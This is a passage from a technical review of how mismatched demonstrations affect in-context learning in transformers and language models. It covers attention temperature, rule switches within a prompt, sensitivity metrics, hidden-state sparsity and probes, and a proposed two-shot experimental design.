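where α is the score for the match and the β's are the scores for the other vectors. With four vectors, α = 5 and every β = 0, the match gets 98% of the attention. If all the scores are equal, it gets 25%, and the model is only averaging the labels.

Pretraining raises α and lowers the β's for the training vectors, but the scores for new vectors depend on how they align with the training vectors. If the new vectors are orthogonal to all the training vectors, every score is equal and the model does no better than guessing, even though the prompt contains the query and its answer. The same happens for a query that points in the average direction of the training vectors, so a new query can fail even when it lies in their span. Garg and colleagues found errors of at most 0.001 when the query repeated a demonstration, but their training inputs had covered every direction.

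Deng and colleagues also report that the language model BERT's errors rose with distance from its training data. When BERT was trained on pairs of sentences from fiction, errors rose on government, telephone and magazine texts but not clearly on travel writing. These experiments used BERT as an ordinary classifier, so they are weak evidence about demonstrations.

### Attention temperature

When a learned rule gives answers of the wrong size, a simple adjustment may help. Attention temperature, τ, is a number that divides the relevance scores before softmax, so a higher temperature spreads attention more evenly. Demir and Doğan analyse an approximate softmax for which the expected error has the form

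a/τ² − b/τ + c

Here a, b and c depend on the pretrained weights and the test distribution. If a and b are positive, the error is lowest at τ = 2a/b.

In the three-weight example, the fixed rule gave 9 instead of 1 with the tripled demonstrations. If the answer is divided by a temperature τ, the squared error is (9/τ − 1)² = 81/τ² − 18/τ + 1, which is smallest at τ = 2 × 81/18 = 9. Dividing by 9 gives the correct answer. But for the query (0, 0, 1) the rule gave 0, which no temperature can change, because temperature only rescales the answer and can't add information that the rule doesn't use.

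This difference may explain why Demir and Doğan report a benefit and Naim and colleagues do not. Demir and Doğan's formula gives the best temperature for a known shift, and using that temperature lowers the error in their simulations. They also report gains for GPT-2 and Llama2-7B on question answering with noisy demonstrations. Naim and colleagues used ordinary softmax and tested models that had stopped responding properly to the size of the labels. A practical drawback of the formula is that it requires knowing how the test inputs, weights and noise are distributed.

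### A switch in the middle of the prompt

So far, every demonstration in a prompt has followed the same rule as the query. If the rule changes partway through, the earlier demonstrations become misleading data. Suppose an input has the label 2 under the old rule and 6 under the new one. Least squares does not distinguish old demonstrations from new ones, so after ten of each it predicts 4. With ten old demonstrations, it needs 90 new ones to bring its prediction within 0.4 of the new label, a tenth of the gap between the two labels, whereas a learner that detected the switch and discarded the old data would need only one.

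*When Context Sticks* (Rød, Streit and colleagues, 2026) tested such switches in small transformers. The inputs had two coordinates, and the labels were weighted sums either of the coordinates (linear) or of their squares (quadratic). Each prompt had up to 20 examples of one kind, then up to 20 of the other, and then a query of the second kind. The models had seen both kinds in training, but never in the same prompt. The "sequential" training schedule used linear functions first and then only quadratic ones, the "mixed" schedule used linear functions first and then a mixture, and the "random" schedule chose between the two kinds at random at every step. Each combination of example counts was tested in 1,000 trials.

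Without misleading examples, the error was almost zero once there were more than two quadratic examples. When linear examples came first, the error rose with their number. Quadratic examples then lowered it, each by less than the one before. Longer runs of linear examples took more quadratic examples to overcome, so no fixed number restored accuracy in every case. The sequential model recovered fastest and the random model slowest. After a long linear run, more quadratic examples barely helped the random model.

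The sequential model probably recovered quickly because it had forgotten some of what it knew about linear functions, which would make linear examples less able to mislead it. The second half of its training used only quadratic functions, and it did much worse when the switch went from quadratic to linear. The other two models behaved similarly in both directions, with long misleading runs raising the error either way.

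When the sequential model had very few quadratic examples, adding a few misleading linear ones lowered its error. Rød and colleagues suspect that the linear examples steered the model towards smaller coefficients, which are a safer guess when there is little evidence. A demonstration from the wrong function can therefore reduce error in a short prompt even if it would increase error in a longer one.

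No training prompt contained a switch, so training did not reward the models for detecting one. Training on prompts with switches might reduce the interference, but the experiment did not test this. Rød and colleagues caution against applying their numbers to large language models.

### From regression to language models

The clearest lesson that may carry over is about coverage. Suppose that every edited film review in the prompts of Qiu and colleagues contained a negated word of praise. A learner with no prior knowledge that used only the positivity of the words would learn that positive words indicate a negative review. A few unedited reviews would correct this, at least in a learner that can represent the effect of negation. This fits the finding that a few unedited reviews prevented much of the loss.

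However, with only edited reviews to learn from, that learner would get every ordinary review wrong, while even Llama-2-7B still got more than half of them right. The regression models start each prompt with no information about the weights, so without demonstrations their best answer is zero. A language model can usually classify a review without demonstrations because it already has knowledge of sentiment, and the demonstrations compete with that knowledge. Demonstrations can therefore also make a language model less accurate than it would be without them. Mismatched reviews pushed several models below their zero-shot accuracy, whereas in the simplest regression example, demonstrations at right angles to the query left the answer at zero, the same as with no demonstrations.

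There is some evidence that language models fall back on familiar functions. Wang and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B tasks such as producing antonyms or translating words, with the letters of every correct answer reversed. The model more often reversed the query word than found the answer and reversed that. Reversing a given word is probably the more common task in pretraining, so the model seems to have applied a familiar operation that only partly fitted the demonstrations. Other researchers have found that large language models can learn various numerical functions from examples in a prompt. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this finding but argue that the pretraining data may have contained similar functions, which is plausible but hard to check.

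Whether a language model literally runs a learning algorithm on its prompt is a separate question. Dai and colleagues (2023), cited by Rød and colleagues, argued that ICL in GPT-style models amounts to implicit fine-tuning. Gröger and colleagues found that fine-tuning and demonstrations changed hidden states in different ways, which counts against taking that claim literally. The regression studies can't settle the question because they tested small transformers whose only training task was ICL.

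The numerical thresholds are the least likely part to carry over to language. There is no natural way to measure the angle between sentiment classification and translation, so a 120° threshold has no direct counterpart. The limit on output size also matters less for a model that chooses between "Positive" and "Negative", because it only has to give the right word the higher score, not produce a number larger than any in its training data. Input scale has no obvious equivalent either. A review in Shakespearean English is unusual in many ways at once, and it is unclear which of them, if any, acts like a tripled input or a missing direction.

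## Measuring sensitivity to structured change

Most of the experiments so far changed the demonstrations and measured accuracy on one kind of query. Demonstrations may also change how sensitive the model is to changes in the query. Adding "not" to a review might lower accuracy a lot after one set of demonstrations and very little after another. Measuring this takes at least two sets of demonstrations and two kinds of query.

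### A difference of differences

Choose a measure M, such as accuracy, and a structured change with a level: 0 for the original queries and δ for queries moved by a fixed amount, such as one added negation. M(D, δ) is the average of the measure over queries at level δ after the model has read demonstrations D. With the demonstrations held fixed, sensitivity is

S(D) = M(D, 0) − M(D, δ)

Now compare matched demonstrations, which come from the same distribution as the level-0 queries, with shifted ones, which do not. The effect of prompt shift on sensitivity is

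S(shifted) − S(matched) = [M(shifted, 0) − M(shifted, δ)] − [M(matched, 0) − M(matched, δ)]

Here is an invented example.

| Demonstrations | Accuracy at level 0 | Accuracy at level δ | Sensitivity | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched | 90% | 70% | 20 points | 80% |
| Shifted | 80% | 78% | 2 points | 79% |

The effect is 2 − 20 = −18 points. Reading down the columns gives the same result, because the shifted demonstrations lower accuracy by 10 points on the original queries and raise it by 8 on the changed ones (−10 − 8 = −18). The −18 combines this loss and gain, so readers can't tell from it alone which is larger. Mean accuracy falls by only one point, so a study that pooled the two kinds of query would find almost no change.

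It is also noisy, because it combines the errors of four averages. With 100 separate queries in each cell, its standard error would be about 8 points. Using the same queries in every cell, each with its own edited version, usually reduces the standard error.

The film-review results of Qiu and colleagues include all the cells needed for a calculation with real data. Level 0 is an ordinary query, and level δ is a query edited to reverse its sentiment. The matched demonstrations are 32 ordinary reviews, and the shifted ones are 32 edited reviews.

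| Model | Sensitivity, no demonstrations | Sensitivity, ordinary | Sensitivity, edited | Effect of prompt shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2.8 | 52.0 | −31.8 | −83.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 18.2 | 19.2 | 4.2 | −15.0 |
| Gemma-4-2B | 47.3 | 53.7 | 54.4 | +0.7 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 8.2 | 3.3 | −0.4 | −3.7 |

Llama-2-7B's negative sensitivity means that it did better on edited queries than on ordinary ones. In this experiment, the edits move the query towards the shifted demonstrations, so the mismatch disappears at level δ. One would therefore expect sensitivity to fall from matching alone. Testing whether demonstrations change the model's response to a different kind of edit requires shifting the demonstrations and the query along separate dimensions, for instance by using Shakespearean demonstrations and adding a negation to the query.

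### Low sensitivity is not robustness

A change in sensitivity can be judged good or bad only alongside accuracy. A model that answers "Positive" to everything has zero sensitivity but is right only half the time on a balanced test. Gemma-4-2B is a less extreme case. Its sensitivity hardly depended on the demonstrations, but edited demonstrations lowered its accuracy by about 17 points on both edited and ordinary queries. For Llama-3.1-70B, the lower sensitivity was a real improvement, because accuracy rose on edited queries and stayed at 100% on ordinary ones.

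A zero-shot row is needed too. In the invented example, suppose the model without demonstrations scores either of these:

| Possible zero-shot result | Accuracy at level 0 | Accuracy at level δ | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 78% | 77% | 1 point |
| Second | 92% | 74% | 18 points |

In the first case, the shifted demonstrations had almost no effect on the model, while the matched ones made it sensitive by raising its score 12 points at level 0 and lowering it 7 points at level δ. In the second case, the model was already sensitive, and the shifted demonstrations removed most of that sensitivity, mainly by lowering its score on the original queries by 12 points. Comparing matched with shifted demonstrations gives the same result in both cases.

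Some changes to the input should have a large effect on the model's output. If a negation reverses the sentiment of a review, a good model should change its answer, so its probability of "Positive" should change sharply while its accuracy stays level. In Zhang and colleagues' image questions, the model showed too little sensitivity because demonstrations chosen for similarity made it rely less on the image it was asked about.

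The choice of scale can also change which prompt appears more sensitive. Suppose accuracy falls from 98% to 90% with matched demonstrations and from 80% to 70% with shifted ones. The shifted prompt is more sensitive in percentage points, dropping 10 points against 8. But errors increase fivefold with the matched prompt and by only half with the shifted one. On a log-odds scale, the drops are 1.7 for the matched prompt and 0.5 for the shifted one, so the matched prompt is more sensitive. Both scales are valid, but a result that holds on only one of them is weak, particularly when some accuracies are near 100% or near guessing.

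### Answers and their probabilities

Accuracy is easy to interpret, and researchers can measure it in a closed model, but it does not reflect changes in probability that leave the answer the same.

Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026), in *Confidence Without Cause*, studied such changes with physics problems. One problem asks for an object's kinetic energy, giving its mass and speed and mentioning that the laboratory floor has an area of 10 m². Three other versions change the area to 20, 40 or 80 m². Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered 36.0 J every time, but the probability it gave to that answer was almost three times as high with the 10 m² floor as with the 80 m² floor.

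The full test has 155 such families of four prompts, with a computer algebra check that the edited detail cannot affect the answer. The sensitivity of a family is

largest value of [log p(correct answer | original) − log p(correct answer | edited version)]

over the three edited versions. A family counts as sensitive if the drop is at least 0.5, which means that the probability falls by a factor of at least 1.65. By this standard, Qwen2.5-7B was sensitive on 70 of 140 families and Llama-3.1-8B on 32. Mishra and colleagues conclude that sensitivity belongs to a pairing of model and problem, since only 25 families were sensitive for both. But those 25 are most of Llama's 32, where chance would give about 16. Some problems seem to be unstable for both models.

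Taking the largest of three drops raises the score. If the four probabilities differed only at random, the score would still be above zero in three quarters of families. The 0.5 threshold filters out small random differences, but not large ones. The score also does not measure any rise in confidence.

Answer probability also depends on how the answer is written. The largest drops came when the distractor, an irrelevant number, was close to the correct answer. In one problem the answer was 6.928 N·m and the distractor was 6.9 N·m, and the probability of the correct answer fell by a factor of more than 20,000. The model may have favored the distractor, but 6.9 is also the correct answer rounded to one decimal place. In five other families, the edit only restated a quantity in different units, such as 0.2 kW for 200 W. All five were sensitive, with very large average drops. Some of these drops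 could have occurred because the model favored a different way of writing the same answer.

### Divergences and gradients

A divergence compares the model's whole output distribution before and after a change, so it does not require a correct answer. A common choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL(p, q) = Σ p(token) × log[ p(token) / q(token) ]

where p is the distribution for the original query and q the one for the changed query. It is zero only if the two are identical. Take the earlier film review, with 0.60 on "Positive", 0.15 on "Negative" and 0.25 on everything else, and imagine two edits. For simplicity, treat everything else as a single token.

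| | Positive | Negative | Other | Share of "Positive" between the two labels | KL from original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0 |
| First edit | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.13 |
| Second edit | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.12 |

The first edit makes the model less likely to give either label but leaves their relative probabilities unchanged. The second makes the two labels almost equally likely. Both edits produce about the same divergence and about the same fall in the probability of "Positive", so only the split of probability between the two labels distinguishes them. A divergence can therefore show that the output distribution changed, but not whether the change was in the judgement, the format or the choice between two synonyms. For answers longer than one token, the divergence must also include the later tokens, which depend on the earlier ones.

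Gradients avoid the need to run a changed query. The network represents each query token as a list of numbers, e, and a gradient gives the rate at which the log-probability of an answer changes as those numbers change. For a small move to e′,

change in log p ≈ gradient · (e′ − e)

This estimate takes little compute and can cover many directions at once, but it is reliable only for small changes, and replacing a word is a larger one. On Tong and colleagues' path from an addition instruction to a subtraction one, a gradient taken at the start would have missed most of the change, because the log-probability moved slowly at first. The points between two words also don't correspond to words, and a gradient cannot directly represent inserting a "not", because that lengthens the prompt. If the measure is the probability rather than its logarithm, the gradient also shrinks as the probability nears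 100%, so a model at 99% can look insensitive simply because its probability has little room to move.

Both kinds of measure require access that users of closed models often lack. Measuring hidden states also requires such access, but it can show changes that do not appear in the output.

### Sparser hidden states on harder inputs

A hidden state is sparse if a few of its entries account for most of its size. Jin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation*, report that the last hidden state becomes sparser as inputs get harder. One of their measures is Top-k Energy:

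Top-k% Energy = (sum of hᵢ² over the largest k% of entries) / (sum of hᵢ² over all entries)

The "largest" entries are those with the largest absolute values. In a hidden state with one entry equal to 3 and nine equal to 1, the Top-10% Energy is 9/18, or 50%. If all ten entries were equal, it would be 10%. Multiplying every entry by the same nonzero number doesn't change this percentage. The researchers also use the ℓ₁ norm, the sum of absolute values, which does depend on the hidden state's overall scale. They interpret a lower norm as a sign of a sparser state.

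They made inputs harder in four ways, each of which changed something else as well:

| Kind of difficulty | Test | What else may change |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Mathematics problems at levels 1 to 5 | Topic, wording and length |
| Answer choices | The same question with 10, 15 or 20 options | Length |
| Conflicting knowledge | A context made false, for example by changing "two" to "9" | How predictable the text is |
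| Long context | The same question after 8,000 to 64,000 tokens of background | Length and amount of irrelevant text |

The last hidden state became sparser in all four. In the long-context test, the middle layers hardly changed, and the difference appeared only in the final layers. False contexts raised the Top-10% Energy of Qwen2.5-3B by only about one percentage point, but did so very consistently (p < 2 × 10⁻²⁹).

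For Qwen2.5-7B on the graded mathematics problems, the correlation between accuracy and Top-10% Energy across difficulty levels was −0.915. Averages over levels hide the variation between problems. On DeepMath-103K, a larger collection with a difficulty score for each problem, the correlation between difficulty and Top-10% Energy was 0.27 for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 0.13 for Qwen2.5-3B, so difficulty accounts for about 7% and 2% of the variation in Top-10% Energy. At layer 8 of the smaller model, the correlation was slightly negative. Sparsity may distinguish a hard set of problems from an easy one, but it is a weak indicator of how hard any single problem is.

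### Sparsity during training

Jin and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on invented facts to see where the pattern comes from. Each fact links two entities by a relation, and logical rules generate further facts from the basic ones. The easy test used facts from the training data, while the medium and hard tests used facts the model had to deduce.

The largest model, with 1.34 billion parameters, showed the full pattern. After 2,500 training steps, its accuracy was 81%, 63% and 38% on the easy, medium and hard tests, and its Top-10% Energy was 45.7%, 45.9% and 46.2%. The hard test also had the highest Top-10% Energy in each of the three smaller models, but the order of the easy and medium tests varied. The paper presents the pattern as emerging only with enough capacity and training.

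These differences are tiny, and the states are barely sparse. If the entries were drawn at random from a normal distribution, the Top-10% Energy would be about 44%.

As training went on, the ℓ₁ norm fell sharply and then rose. Jin and colleagues interpret this as the model first discarding irrelevant features and then spreading what it has learned across more features. On this view, hidden states are dense for familiar inputs and sparse for unfamiliar ones. They support this account with a mathematical model in which weight decay, a training penalty that shrinks the weights, causes the early fall. But their description of the experiment specifies no weight decay, so this part of the theory can't explain the fall they observed.

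### Choosing demonstrations by sparsity

Jin and colleagues also use sparsity to choose demonstrations. Their method sorts a pool of worked examples into difficulty levels by the ℓ₁ norm of the last hidden state. For each query, it finds examples with similar meaning and keeps those at the query's level. Qwen2.5-7B scored 76.60% on MATH-500 with this method and 75.20% with Auto-CoT, an earlier method that builds worked demonstrations automatically.

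The test has 500 problems, so the gain is seven problems. Each score has a standard error of about 1.9 points. A baseline that uses the same similarity search but picks the difficulty level at random would show how much the sparsity step contributes.

None of the experiments puts shifted demonstrations in a few-shot prompt. The closest experiment places a short context before a question, such as "What color are mangoes on the inside?", and measures the last hidden state of Qwen2.5-1.5B.

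| Context | Example | ℓ₁ norm | Top-10% Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Related | On the inside, bananas are white. | 5,067 | 67.2% |
| Irrelevant | The capital of Canada is Ottawa. | 5,072 | 67.7% |
| False | On the inside, bananas are green. | 4,939 | 69.4% |
| Random word | Promotion | 3,689 | 82.0% |

The paper describes a gradient of sparsity that follows the degree of shift. Most of that gradient comes from the random word, which differs from the other contexts in length and grammar as well as in meaning. Comparing the related and irrelevant sentences comes closest to testing a change of domain, but their sparsity differs by half a percentage point, and the ℓ₁ norm gives the opposite ordering. The contexts are also single statements, not input-output pairs, so they are poor substitutes for demonstrations.

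### The shot vector

Matsutani and colleagues measured what demonstrations do to the hidden states of an unchanged query. In their fruit puzzles, where each query includes a walk around a hidden map, the shot vector is

average hidden state of the query's walk with demonstrations − the same average without them

This vector is nearly at right angles to the few directions that encode the map. A random vector in a space of 2,560 dimensions also typically makes an angle of more than 88° with any given plane, so the researchers do not base their argument on the angle.

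Other evidence comes from probes, simple classifiers trained to read information from hidden states. Probes trained separately for each number of demonstrations recovered the map about equally well. But probes trained on few-shot prompts failed on zero-shot prompts, even though the hidden states encoded the map in both cases, because they encoded it in different directions. Anyone who trains a probe on prompts with matched demonstrations and applies it to prompts with shifted ones may therefore mistake a change of direction for a loss of information.

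To test whether the model used the map, the researchers erased it from the hidden states and compared the damage with that from erasing random directions. The extra damage from erasing the map was greater with demonstrations than without them. This measure is also a difference of differences, and it gives stronger evidence of a link between the hidden states and the answer than the vector does.

The shot vector is not a measure of sensitivity in the sense used here, because the query stays the same. The corresponding measure for hidden states h would be the length of

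[h(shifted, δ) − h(shifted, 0)] − [h(matched, δ) − h(matched, 0)]

If a set of demonstrations added the same vector to every query's hidden state, that vector would cancel in each bracket. Demonstrations can therefore shift the hidden states at some layer by a large amount without altering how they change when the query changes. In practice the shift is unlikely to cancel completely, because Gröger and colleagues found that the effect of demonstrations depends on the input.

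### Probes that predict sensitivity

Mishra and colleagues tested whether a model's hidden states could be used to predict that it will be sensitive. They trained a probe on Qwen2.5-7B's hidden states at the last token of the prompt, averaged over the four versions of each physics problem, and tested it on families not used in training. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a random sensitive family above a random stable one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

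| Predictor | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Probe on hidden states | 0.760 |
| Entropy of the next-token distribution | 0.727 |
| Words of the prompt | 0.651 |
| Chain-of-thought text | 0.599 |
| Another language model as judge | 0.480 |

The probe provides some information about sensitivity, but not clearly more than entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about its next token. The two performed about equally in a paired statistical comparison. The probe's score of 0.760 comes from the best of the 28 layers, so it may slightly overstate the probe's performance.

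The researchers checked whether the probe was only detecting problems that the model gets wrong. After they removed the part explained by a second probe for correctness, the AUROC was still 0.738. On 15 new families, a version of the probe with fixed weights scored 0.820 overall but only 0.67 to 0.69 within each type of edit, so part of the overall score must come from telling the types apart.

In 20 strongly sensitive families, disabling four attention heads overcorrected the drop in confidence. The average correction was 1.87 times the original drop, so a fall of 1 became a rise of 0.87. On average, the model's confidence still depended on the irrelevant number, but in the opposite direction. Random disturbances of the same size had almost no effect, which is good evidence that these heads matter.

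Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, give a reason to prefer such causal evidence. They wanted to predict whether a model's answers would be correct after the prompts shifted. In one task, the model decides whether a price lies between two limits, and a shifted prompt might replace the dollar sign with a lira sign. An ordinary probe can use any feature that correlated with correct answers in the original prompts, even if the model doesn't rely on it.

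Huang and colleagues instead located the part of the hidden state that carries an intermediate result, such as whether the price is above the lower limit. They copied it from the test prompt into other prompts and checked that the output changed accordingly. Across five tasks, this method improved the average AUROC for predicting correctness by 13.84% compared with earlier methods. However, it requires a known mechanism for the task and does not predict sensitivity.

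### Shift, difficulty, length or unfamiliarity

A hidden-state signal that rises when demonstrations and query differ may not be tracking the difference. Shakespearean demonstrations are also less familiar than modern ones, probably harder to interpret, and often split into more tokens. A crossed design can separate the mismatch from the style. It uses each style once as demonstrations and once as the query, and compares

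(modern, Shakespearean) + (Shakespearean, modern) − (modern, modern) − (Shakespearean, Shakespearean)

where each pair gives the demonstrations first and the query second. Suppose, as an invented case, that Top-10% Energy is 50% when everything is modern, that Shakespearean demonstrations add 2 points and that a Shakespearean query adds 3, with no effect of mismatch. The four values, in the order above, are 53%, 52%, 50% and 55%, and the result is zero. Comparing only the two prompts with a modern query would have given 2 points, which looks like an effect of prompt shift. The cancellation works only if the two styles have separate, additive effects, so it is worth checking on more than one scale.

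Prompt length needs its own control. Adding neutral text can bring two prompts to the same number of tokens, but this is also a change and should be tested alone. Existing results rule out length as the only cause of sparsity, since false contexts can be about as long as true ones, and the sparsest state in the mango test followed the shortest context. Length may also affect the shot vector, because each solved puzzle moves the query further from the start of the prompt. A prefix of equal length without solved puzzles would show how much of the vector is due to position.

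Difficulty and unfamiliarity are the hardest to separate, because models usually do worse on what they have seen less of. One approach is to compare modern and Shakespearean queries that the model answers equally well without demonstrations. If the signal still differs, that kind of difficulty cannot explain it. The opposite control varies difficulty while keeping familiarity fixed, which requires knowing what the model was trained on. Jin and colleagues come close to this with invented facts. By their description, the medium and hard tests both used facts missing from training, and the hard test was harder because several answers could fit. The hidden states were still slightly sparser on the hard test, so sparsity must depend on more than whether a fact appeared in training. It may depend on ambiguity. If so, a simple measure of output uncertainty might work as well, as entropy nearly did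 for the physics problems, and any hidden-state signal should be required to outperform it.

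## Two-shot prompts as a controlled test

A mismatch between demonstrations and query usually comes with other differences, such as length, order and shared words. To separate their effects, a researcher has to run the same demonstrations in many arrangements, and the number of arrangements grows very quickly with the number of demonstrations. With only two demonstrations, the researcher can run every arrangement.

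No published study appears to have used two-shot prompts as a controlled test of shifted demonstrations. The nearest evidence comes from studies that include two demonstrations as one condition among several. *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* (2023), for example, sampled between 2 and 128 examples from one dataset, with ten different sets for each number, and also tested models on other datasets. This shows how accuracy changes when the queries come from a different dataset, but not how matched and shifted demonstrations compare on the same query.

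### Why two

A prompt needs at least two demonstrations to show both labels of a two-label task. A one-shot prompt shows only one, which can distort the model's answers. *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (2026) tested one-shot prompts for natural language inference, in which a model judges whether one sentence follows from another. On the MNLI dataset, the predictions of one model, Phi-4, collapsed to a single class.

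The paper measured such imbalances by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and true shares of each label. If half the true labels are positive and half are negative, and a model answers "Positive" 80% of the time, the distance is 0.3. Among the one-shot prompts, those with an "entailment" demonstration had the smallest distance. But on MNLI, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2 came closer to the true shares with no demonstration.

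Tasks with more labels need more demonstrations to cover them all. *Does an LLM Need the Citation Sentence?* (2026) sorts citations into six classes by purpose, so a three-shot prompt leaves half of the classes without an example. The paper also tested a six-shot prompt with one example per class, but the test sample was too small to show whether leaving classes out reduced accuracy.

The other reason for choosing two is the number of possible prompts. Suppose each of k reviews exists in a matched and a shifted version, the reviews can appear in any order, and there are two kinds of query. The number of prompts is then

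2ᵏ × k! × 2

This gives 16 prompts for two demonstrations, 768 for four and more than 20 million for eight. Two short reviews also add only a few dozen tokens, which limits how much the versions can differ in length.

### Sixteen prompts

The design starts from one positive and one negative review, each in modern and Shakespearean English. The first demonstration can be in either style, and so can the second. The positive review can come first or last, and the query can be an original review or an edited one, for example with an added negation. Here is one of the 16 combinations:

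```
Review: The plot doth drag, and all its jests fall flat.
Sentiment: Negative

Review: You will love every minute of this film.
Sentiment: Positive

Review: The acting is not superb.
Sentiment:
```

Two more prompts, one for each kind of query, have no demonstrations and provide the zero-shot baseline.

The following accuracies are invented. They are averages over both label orders and many pairs of reviews.

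| First demonstration | Second demonstration | Original queries | Negated queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern | Modern | 92% | 80% |
| Shakespearean | Modern | 90% | 80% |
| Modern | Shakespearean | 86% | 79% |
| Shakespearean | Shakespearean | 80% | 77% |

On the original queries, shifting both demonstrations lowers the score by 12 points. Shifting only the first lowers it by 2 points and shifting only the second by 6, so the one next to the query matters more. Shifting both lowers the score by 4 points more than the sum of these two drops, so a single modern demonstration prevents some of the harm, much as a few ordinary reviews did in the 32-shot prompts of Qiu and colleagues. Sensitivity to negation, the drop from one column to the next, falls from 12 points with two modern demonstrations to 3 with two Shakespearean ones.

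In a prompt with one demonstration in each style, style predicts the label perfectly. In the example prompt, the Shakespearean review is negative and the modern one is positive. A model that relied on this pattern would label every modern query "Positive", but so would a model that repeated the last label. Putting the modern review first distinguishes the two, because a model that relied on style would still answer "Positive" while one that repeated the last label would answer "Negative". Accuracy alone would not reveal either behavior, so the results should also include the share of "Positive" answers.

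### Confounds and controls

Recency bias is a tendency to favour whatever came last. Running each two-shot prompt in both orders controls for it, but swapping the demonstrations changes both the last label and the last text, so a single pair is not enough to tell which change affected the output. Averaging over many pairs evens out the differences between individual texts and leaves any general preference for the first or last label.

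In their simplest forms, both main accounts of ICL predict that the order of demonstrations has no effect. Bayesian updating multiplies the demonstrations' likelihoods, and the one-step regression rule adds their contributions, so reordering them changes neither result. An order effect in a two-shot prompt therefore contradicts both of these simple forms. According to *The Mystery of In-Context Learning*, a survey by Zhou, Li and colleagues (2023), Shen and colleagues found that ICL and gradient descent differ in their sensitivity to demonstration order.

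A two-shot prompt with one demonstration per label is balanced, but it cannot be used to measure the effect of grouping demonstrations by label, because two demonstrations with different labels cannot be interleaved. *Seeing the Unseen* (2026), a study of detecting illicit promotion online, found that putting all the demonstrations of one class at the beginning or end of a prompt lowered accuracy, particularly when there were many of them.

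Balanced labels are not always necessary for good accuracy. De Wynter (2025) gave GPT-4o only negative examples in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, a large study of problems written in artificial symbols. Average accuracy matched or exceeded that with the usual mix of positive and negative examples, though the results varied more. A balanced pair is still useful because it rules out label counts as the reason for a difference between matched and shifted prompts.

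Every prompt, including the zero-shot ones, should also have the same instruction, layout and label words. Otherwise the demonstrations may raise accuracy just by showing what an answer looks like.

Length and overlap with the query are harder to control, because rewriting a review in Shakespearean English changes both. It can help to add a third version of each review, a modern English paraphrase with about as many tokens and as little overlap with the queries as the Shakespearean version. If this paraphrase lowers accuracy by the same amount, the old-fashioned style is probably not the cause.

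### Order and position

In longer prompts, order can matter almost as much as the choice of examples. In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) drew ten sets of demonstrations for each task and arranged each set in ten orders. They tested models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters, as well as GPT-5 Nano, on prompts with 8 to 28 demonstrations. Accuracy varied by a standard deviation of 2.0 points on average when they reordered a set, and 2.3 when they replaced it. For GPT-5 Nano, order mattered slightly more than the choice of examples.

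Some of this spread may be due to chance, since the test had 500 questions. If a new order randomly switched 50 answers between right and wrong, accuracy would typically move by about 1.4 points even if neither order was better in general. Li, Wang and colleagues found that orders chosen on separate labelled data performed well on the test questions, which suggests part of the effect is real. But the best order for one set of mathematics problems was no better than average on another, so an order effect measured on one dataset cannot be used to correct results on a different one.

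Evidence about shorter and longer prompts is mixed:

- *Seeing the Unseen* found that order mattered most in binary tasks with few demonstrations and hardly at all with many. A two-shot binary test is therefore where a large effect is most likely.
- *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) found that order mattered little in classification, but mattered more as the number of demonstrations rose in reasoning tasks. It used Qwen2.5-14B for classification and Qwen3-14B for reasoning, so the difference may come partly from the models.
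- De Wynter found only small changes in accuracy from shuffling a fixed set of demonstrations.

The position of the whole block of demonstrations also affects accuracy. In *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt* (EMNLP 2025), Cobbina and Zhou moved the same five demonstrations between four places: the start and end of the system prompt, and the start and end of the user's message. They tested ten open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on eight tasks. Averaged over the models, placing the demonstrations at the start of the system prompt improved accuracy over zero-shot the most on four classification and question-answering datasets.

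Smaller models were usually more sensitive to the position of the demonstrations. Moving the block of demonstrations changed up to 45.5% of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model's predictions about the topics of news articles. On natural language inference, moving the block from the user's message to the start of the system prompt changed more than 20% of answers for the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and less than 10% for the 70-billion-parameter one. But the larger Llama did much better on school mathematics with the demonstrations at the end of the user's message than at the start of the system prompt, and no position was best in every case.

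Many of the paper's percentages are multiples of 0.5, which suggests about 200 test items per condition, too few to measure small differences in accuracy reliably. The results for summaries also need caution because a summary counted as changed if its word-overlap score moved by more than 0.05, a low threshold for free text.

Demonstrations at the end of the user's message come after the query. Information in these models moves only forwards, so these demonstrations cannot change the hidden states of the query's words and can affect only what the model computes afterwards. A two-shot study should therefore keep the demonstrations in one place and report where they were. If the shop with the kettle reviews keeps its demonstrations in the system prompt, a test with demonstrations in the user's message may not predict how the shop's prompt will perform.

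### The luck of the pair

A single pair of reviews may be unusually helpful or misleading. In *Active Example Selection for In-Context Learning* (2022), the best and worst of 30 random sequences of four demonstrations differed by more than 30 points of accuracy on each of four tasks. On three of the tasks, the worst sequence did worse than guessing. The paper used GPT-2 and small versions of GPT-3, so the spread is probably smaller for current models. Still, a two-shot prompt has even fewer demonstrations to offset an unusual one.

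Testing one pair on more queries does not solve this problem. All the queries share that pair, so if one of its reviews happens to be misleading, it can mislead the model on all of them at once. If a study uses P pairs and tests each on n different queries, the variance of the average effect is

σ²(pairs)/P + σ²(queries)/(P × n)

Here σ(pairs) is the standard deviation of the true effect across pairs, and σ(queries) is the standard deviation between queries that share a pair. Suppose σ(pairs) is 8 points and σ(queries) is 40 points.

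| Design | Comparisons | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 pair, 1,000 queries | 1,000 | 8.1 points |
| 10 pairs, 100 queries each | 1,000 | 2.8 points |
| 50 pairs, 20 queries each | 1,000 | 1.7 points |

A researcher who used one pair and treated the 1,000 queries as independent would report a standard error of 1.3 points, less than a sixth of the true figure.

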